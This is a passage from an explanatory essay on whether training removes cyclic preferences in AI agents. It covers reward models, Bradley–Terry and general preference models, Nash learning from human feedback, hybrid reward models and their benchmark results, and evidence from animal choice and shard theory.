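An agent that doesn't generalise in this way has to encounter the losing comparison itself to learn from it. Evolution has the same limitation. According to Houston, McNamara and Steer, in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, several behavioural rules may do well in the environment where they evolved, but some of them may do very badly in a new one, such as a laboratory. Likewise, an agent trained on options that are easy to rank may have a cycle among closely matched options it has never encountered.

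An agent that meets the pair but always takes C over A earns 1 point each time and may never learn that A would have earned 3. In general, a learner that expects little from untried actions and always takes the action with the highest estimated reward can repeat its first rewarded action forever.

The loss also has to be large enough to detect. Suppose rewards vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1. A difference of 2 points between two options equals two standard errors after about two trials of each, but a difference of 0.1 points takes about 800 trials of each.

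Many training methods also penalise an agent for moving away from its starting behaviour. The penalty is usually a constant τ times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. In a single choice between A and C, where A earns 2 points more, the agent maximises its expected score minus the penalty by multiplying its starting odds of choosing A by exp(2/τ). If it starts by choosing C 90 percent of the time and τ is 1, it still chooses C 55 percent of the time after training.

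Finally, training has to penalize the mistaken choice in particular. Suppose the agent owns A, swaps it for C, swaps C for B and B for A, and pays a fee each time. Only the swap from A to C was a mistake. If the agent always makes all three swaps and learns only the total loss, it cannot tell which swap was the mistake, and it may learn to refuse swaps in general. It then stops losing money, but may still take C when given a free choice between A and C. To identify the mistake, it would have to make the swaps separately some of the time.

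### When the agent can only change its weights

Training can select only among rules the agent can follow. Suppose the judge of the three philosophers decides by weighted majority, and training can change only the weights. The reward is the total score of the philosopher the judge picks, so choosing Fumi over Dina loses 8 points. Training can correct this by giving depth more than half the weight, which makes depth a dictator.

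A fourth philosopher, Gail, scores 4 for depth, 9 for elegance and 9 for funniness. Like Fumi, Gail beats Dina on elegance and funniness but loses on depth, so a weighted majority vote must give the same result in both comparisons. Yet Gail is worth 11 points more than Dina, while Fumi is worth 8 points less. The table gives the reward from each comparison.

| Comparison | Equal weights | Depth decides | Adding the scores |
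|---|---|---|---|
| Dina or Ellie | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Ellie or Fumi | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Fumi or Dina | 3 | 11 | 11 |
| Gail or Dina | 22 | 11 | 22 |
| Total | 43 | 40 | 51 |

If the four comparisons are equally common, no choice of weights scores more than 43 points. Training therefore leaves the cycle in place, even though the judge loses 8 points every time one of the comparisons comes up. To score higher, the judge would have to learn a rule that takes the size of differences into account.

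### Training on a majority's preferences

In these examples, the reward gives each option one number, so a cycle can only reduce the agent's reward. Developers of language models often train on people's comparisons between two responses. The review *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the majority preferences among annotators can then form a cycle. Suppose a third of the annotators rank three responses A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. If an agent earns a point whenever it picks the response that most annotators prefer, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A earns three points on the three pairs, while any agent with a ranking earns at most two. Training would then create a cycle in an agent that did not have one.

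The usual method avoids this because it first turns the comparisons into one reward per response. It relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer y to y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y over y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′))

Like any rule that gives each option one fixed number, this model cannot represent a cycle. If developers fit it to the annotators above, with equally many comparisons of each pair, it replaces the cycle with a tie by giving all three responses the same reward. It then predicts an even split on each pair, although two-thirds of the annotators prefer the same response.

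When the majorities are unequal, the reward model produces a ranking. Suppose Condorcet's sixty voters were annotators who compared every pair. The fitted rewards would rank the options by the total votes each wins across its two comparisons, which is 69 for B, 58 for A and 53 for C. Training would favour B, although 33 of the 60 annotators prefer A to B. The ranking also depends on how often each pair is compared. In the symmetric cycle, comparing A with B twice as often as the other pairs gives A the highest reward. The reward model removes the cycle from the training signal, but the annotators' majority preferences still conflict.

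General preference models can keep the cycle. One of them, which Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, use as a starting point, gives each response a vector v and computes a score for each pair:

s(y, y′) = vᵀWv′

W is a matrix chosen so that swapping the two responses reverses the sign of the score. In the simplest version, responses are points on a circle, and the score of one over another is the sine of the angle from the first to the second. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle. Each beats the next with a score of 0.87, which corresponds to a win probability of about 70 percent.

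With such a model there may be no best response, so the developer needs another target for the policy, meaning the probabilities with which the agent gives each response. Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two policies, in which each tries to produce the response that people prefer. The target is an equilibrium, a policy π that does as well as possible against its strongest rival π′:

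max over π, min over π′, of P(π over π′)

*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that such an equilibrium is the same as a maximal lottery, so in a symmetric three-way cycle it gives each option a probability of one third. For Condorcet's voters, it gives A the highest probability, although B has the highest Bradley–Terry reward.

*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies this approach to diffusion models rather than language models. It adds a KL penalty that keeps both players close to a reference policy.

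### Training can circle around the equilibrium

Training may not end at an equilibrium even if one exists. In one common method, self-play preference optimisation, each update raises the probability of responses that people would prefer to the policy's current ones. If the policy mostly gives A, updates favour C. As C becomes common, they favour B, and then A again.

In a symmetric cycle, these updates move the policy away from the equilibrium, where each of the three responses has probability one third. The product of the three probabilities is highest at that point, and each exact update lowers it unless the policy is already there. Huang and colleagues prove that their version of the method approaches an equilibrium, but the proof covers the average of all the policies from the training run. A developer who keeps only the last policy may get an agent that strongly favours whichever response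 was gaining when training stopped. A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy can dampen the circling.

### Separating a ranking from a cycle

Huang and colleagues combine the Bradley–Terry model with the general preference model. Their hybrid gives each response both a reward and a vector:

s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + vᵀWv′

The rewards represent a ranking, and the vectors capture what it leaves out. We can split Condorcet's majorities in a similar way by hand. Each candidate's average margin, counting zero against itself, serves as its reward, which gives −1.3 for A, 6 for B and −4.7 for C. The differences between these rewards form the transitive part of the margins, and the remainder is the cyclic part.

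| Preference | Majority margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 6 | −7.3 | 13.3 |
| B over C | 24 | 10.7 | 13.3 |
| C over A | 10 | −3.3 | 13.3 |

The transitive part ranks the candidates B, A, C. The cyclic part is the same size for all three pairs and is large enough to reverse the ranking in two of them.

The hybrid is most useful when one response beats several others that form a cycle, because it can give the winner a high reward. Points on a circle cannot represent this case. A response beats only those less than 180 degrees ahead of it, so the others would all have to lie within half the circle, where they would form a ranking. Longer vectors can represent some such cases, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length, there are cycles that the vectors cannot represent together with an overall winner.

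They tested this on artificial preferences among four responses, where one response beat the other three and those three formed a cycle. The hybrid and a general preference model with four-dimensional vectors both learned first which response was best, which raised their accuracy from about 50 to 75 percent, and then learned the cycle. The hybrid finished the first stage faster and ended with higher accuracy. With two-dimensional vectors, the general model failed to learn the cycle.

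On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the gains were small. With Gemma-2B as the base model, the hybrid averaged 57.6 percent, compared with 55.9 for Bradley–Terry and 56.4 for the best general preference model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the hybrid averaged 71.0 percent and the other two 70.1. Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's lead on questions with several equally good answers, but with Llama this lead was 74.51 to 73.53 percent, which matches 76 and 75 correct answers out of 102.

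The benchmark tests whether a model can tell good answers from bad ones, so a higher score is not evidence that people's preferences contain cycles. The two parts of the hybrid were also not fully separate. The theory requires the vectors to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged 0.13 and −0.51. Huang and colleagues accept that the cyclic part may have captured some of the ranking.

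They also used the hybrid to train language models, emphasising the ranking first and gradually adding the cycle. At step t, the transitive part has a weight of 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part 1 − 1/√t. The cyclic part has zero weight at the first step, half its normal weight at the fourth, and nearly its full weight much later.

On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the resulting model had a win rate of 46.8 percent, compared with 40.9 percent after training with Bradley–Terry rewards and 42.1 percent with the general preference model. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the gradual schedule added 1.75 points to the hybrid's win rate. In one comparison on a third benchmark, however, the fixed version scored higher, 8.42 against 8.14. These results suggest that the hybrid provides a useful training signal. But the benchmarks measure the quality of a model's answers, so a model that scores well could still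 have cycles in its own choices.

### Cycles as a side effect of a good rule

Even with one fixed reward per option, the most successful rule may produce cycles if the agent has other limitations. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, studied an agent that compares two options one criterion at a time and adds up the values. On each criterion, it reduces the lower value by multiplying it by 1 − w.

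Suppose w is one half, and the judge compares the evenly spaced philosophers, who have 3 points each. Against Ellie, Dina's scores of 2, 0 and 1 total 3, because they count in full where she leads. Ellie's scores of 1, 2 and 0 total 2.5, because her 1 for depth, where she trails Dina, counts half. So Dina beats Ellie, and in the same way Ellie beats Fumi and Fumi beats Dina. This cycle does no harm, since all three are equally good. With the original scores, Dina beats Fumi by 10.5 to 3 and there is no cycle, because large differences still count.

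The rule helps when noise enters late, after the agent has compared the values. Suppose one option scores 6, 4 and 5 on three criteria and the other scores 5, 3 and 6. The totals are 15 and 14, a lead of 1. Halving the lower score on each criterion gives 12.5 and 10, a lead of 2.5. If noise with a standard deviation of 3 then affects the difference, halving raises the chance of choosing the better option from 63 to 80 percent.

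The rule sometimes favours the wrong option. An option scoring 5, 5 and 1 beats one scoring 4, 4 and 6 by 10.5 to 10, although its true total is lower, at 11 against 14. In the simulations by Tsetsos and colleagues, the gain in accuracy outweighed such mistakes when there was enough late noise. Without late noise, plain addition was best.

In one experiment, 28 people watched two series of nine bars and tried to choose the series with the greater average height. When the averages were equal, 61 to 63 percent of their choices favoured the series that was higher in six of the nine pairs, and these choices formed a cycle. Counting the pairs in which each series was higher cannot explain all their behaviour, because they also tended to prefer series with more variable heights.

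In another experiment, bars represented job candidates' intelligence, motivation and experience, and participants saw the same three candidates repeatedly. Eleven of 21 participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, but only three violated the triangle inequality, so a mixture of rankings might explain most of the results. Tsetsos and colleagues reply that the triangle inequality test, which is stricter, can miss real cycles when choices are noisy. *Recasting a biologically motivated computational model* (2017) shows how to interpret their model within a random utility framework.

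Across four experiments with 93 people, those with more late noise gave less weight to losing values, with correlations from 0.52 to 0.81. This is consistent with the rule compensating for noise, but does not show that it evolved to do so. The argument also relies on the assumption that the brain cannot amplify both options' values equally. If it could do so strongly enough, it might overcome the noise without producing cycles. A program that adds numbers exactly has no late noise to overcome, so this argument does not justify using the rule there.

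### Cycles that earn the most

McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, found a case in which an agent does best by having cyclic preferences. According to the University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection*, their model assumes that the options available now indicate which ones will be available soon, and that at least one option takes a different amount of time to handle.

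In a simplified version, an animal has 20 minutes to eat. Food A provides 20 units of energy and takes 20 minutes to eat, B provides 8 units and takes 5 minutes, and C provides 18 units and takes 10 minutes. A and C disappear unless the animal starts eating them at once, while B stays available if it was there at the start. No new food appears.

| Foods available | Results of the two choices | Best choice |
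|---|---|---|
| A and B | A: 20 units; B four times: 32 units | B |
| B and C | B four times: 32 units; C, then B twice: 34 units | C |
| C and A | C, then nothing: 18 units; A: 20 units | A |

The animal does best by choosing B over A, C over B and A over C. Training on total energy would reinforce this cycle, even if every comparison occurred and the learner attributed each loss to the choice that caused it.

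But the cycle disappears when we describe the results more fully. "C, then B twice" gives 34 units, "B four times" 32, "A" 20 and "C, then nothing" 18, which is a consistent ranking. C leads to different results on different menus, as staying at home did in Gustafsson's mountaineer example. A designer who treated this cycle as an error and forced the agent to rank A, B and C would make it collect less energy.

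Animal studies give some idea of how often preference cycles remain after natural selection. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* cites evidence of transitive choice in primates, birds, fish, bees, fruit flies, worms and slime moulds. Male fruit flies' choices among females of ten strains formed a complete ranking. If each pairwise preference were a coin toss, the chance of such a ranking would be about one in ten million.

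*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* describes an exception. It traces intransitive choices in worms to single sensory neurons, where one option alters the neuron's response to another. This resembles a score that depends on the competing option rather than a vote among criteria.

### Whether internal conflicts settle

Writers on shards and subagents also expect some internal conflicts to disappear, but their reasons don't depend on rewarding each comparison. Shard theory predicts that shards that pursue a goal strategically in every context will gain control over those that only react to particular situations. For example, a shard for staying healthy might keep a person away from sweet shops. The shard for sweets then has fewer chances to act and be reinforced, so it gradually weakens.

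The earlier example of cake, soup and salad shows that this could either remove a cycle or hide it. That cycle arose because the health shard became active only when cake was on the menu. If the shard becomes active on every menu, the total bids are 3 for salad, 2 for cake and 1 for soup, and the agent has a consistent ranking. But if the shard learns to avoid places that serve cake, the agent never has to choose between cake and another dish. Its preferences still form a cycle, and training no longer includes the comparisons that could correct it.

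Negotiation might also make an agent's choices consistent. *Shard Theory* suggests that in large networks some shards may be sophisticated enough to model as negotiating with one another, which might explain how moral reflection changes people's values. Whether negotiation ends a cycle depends on its rules. If any two of the three criteria for comparing the philosophers can overturn an agreement, every choice is unstable, because two criteria always prefer another philosopher. Wentworth's argument about subagents assumes binding commitments. With those, depth could get Dina chosen in exchange for yielding to the other criteria in later decisions, since it has 10 points at stake and they have only one each.

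Other writers on shards expect less agreement. In one account, reinforcement learning leaves a system with a range of overlapping values, so by default it is uncertain about what it wants. Shard theory also holds that an agent's final values depend heavily on the order of its experiences. So even if its internal conflicts settle, the resulting ranking may not be the one that earns the most reward. The agent with options worth 3, 2 and 1 can end its cycle by reversing any one of its three preferences. Reversing C over A gives the best ranking, but reversing B over C gives the ranking C, A, B, which puts the worst option first.

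There is little direct evidence on these predictions. More capable language models tend to have fewer cycles, but that trend comes from comparing different models, not from following one model through training. Shard theorists found signs of several influences, active in different situations, in a network trained to solve mazes. Such influences can evidently survive training, but this doesn't show that they produce cycles.

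A better test would start with an agent that has known cycles, leave one comparison from each cycle out of training, and save copies of the agent during training. If training removes only the cycles where it included the comparison that had to be reversed, the agent is correcting its choices pair by pair. If it removes the other cycles too, the agent is probably developing something closer to a single score for each option.
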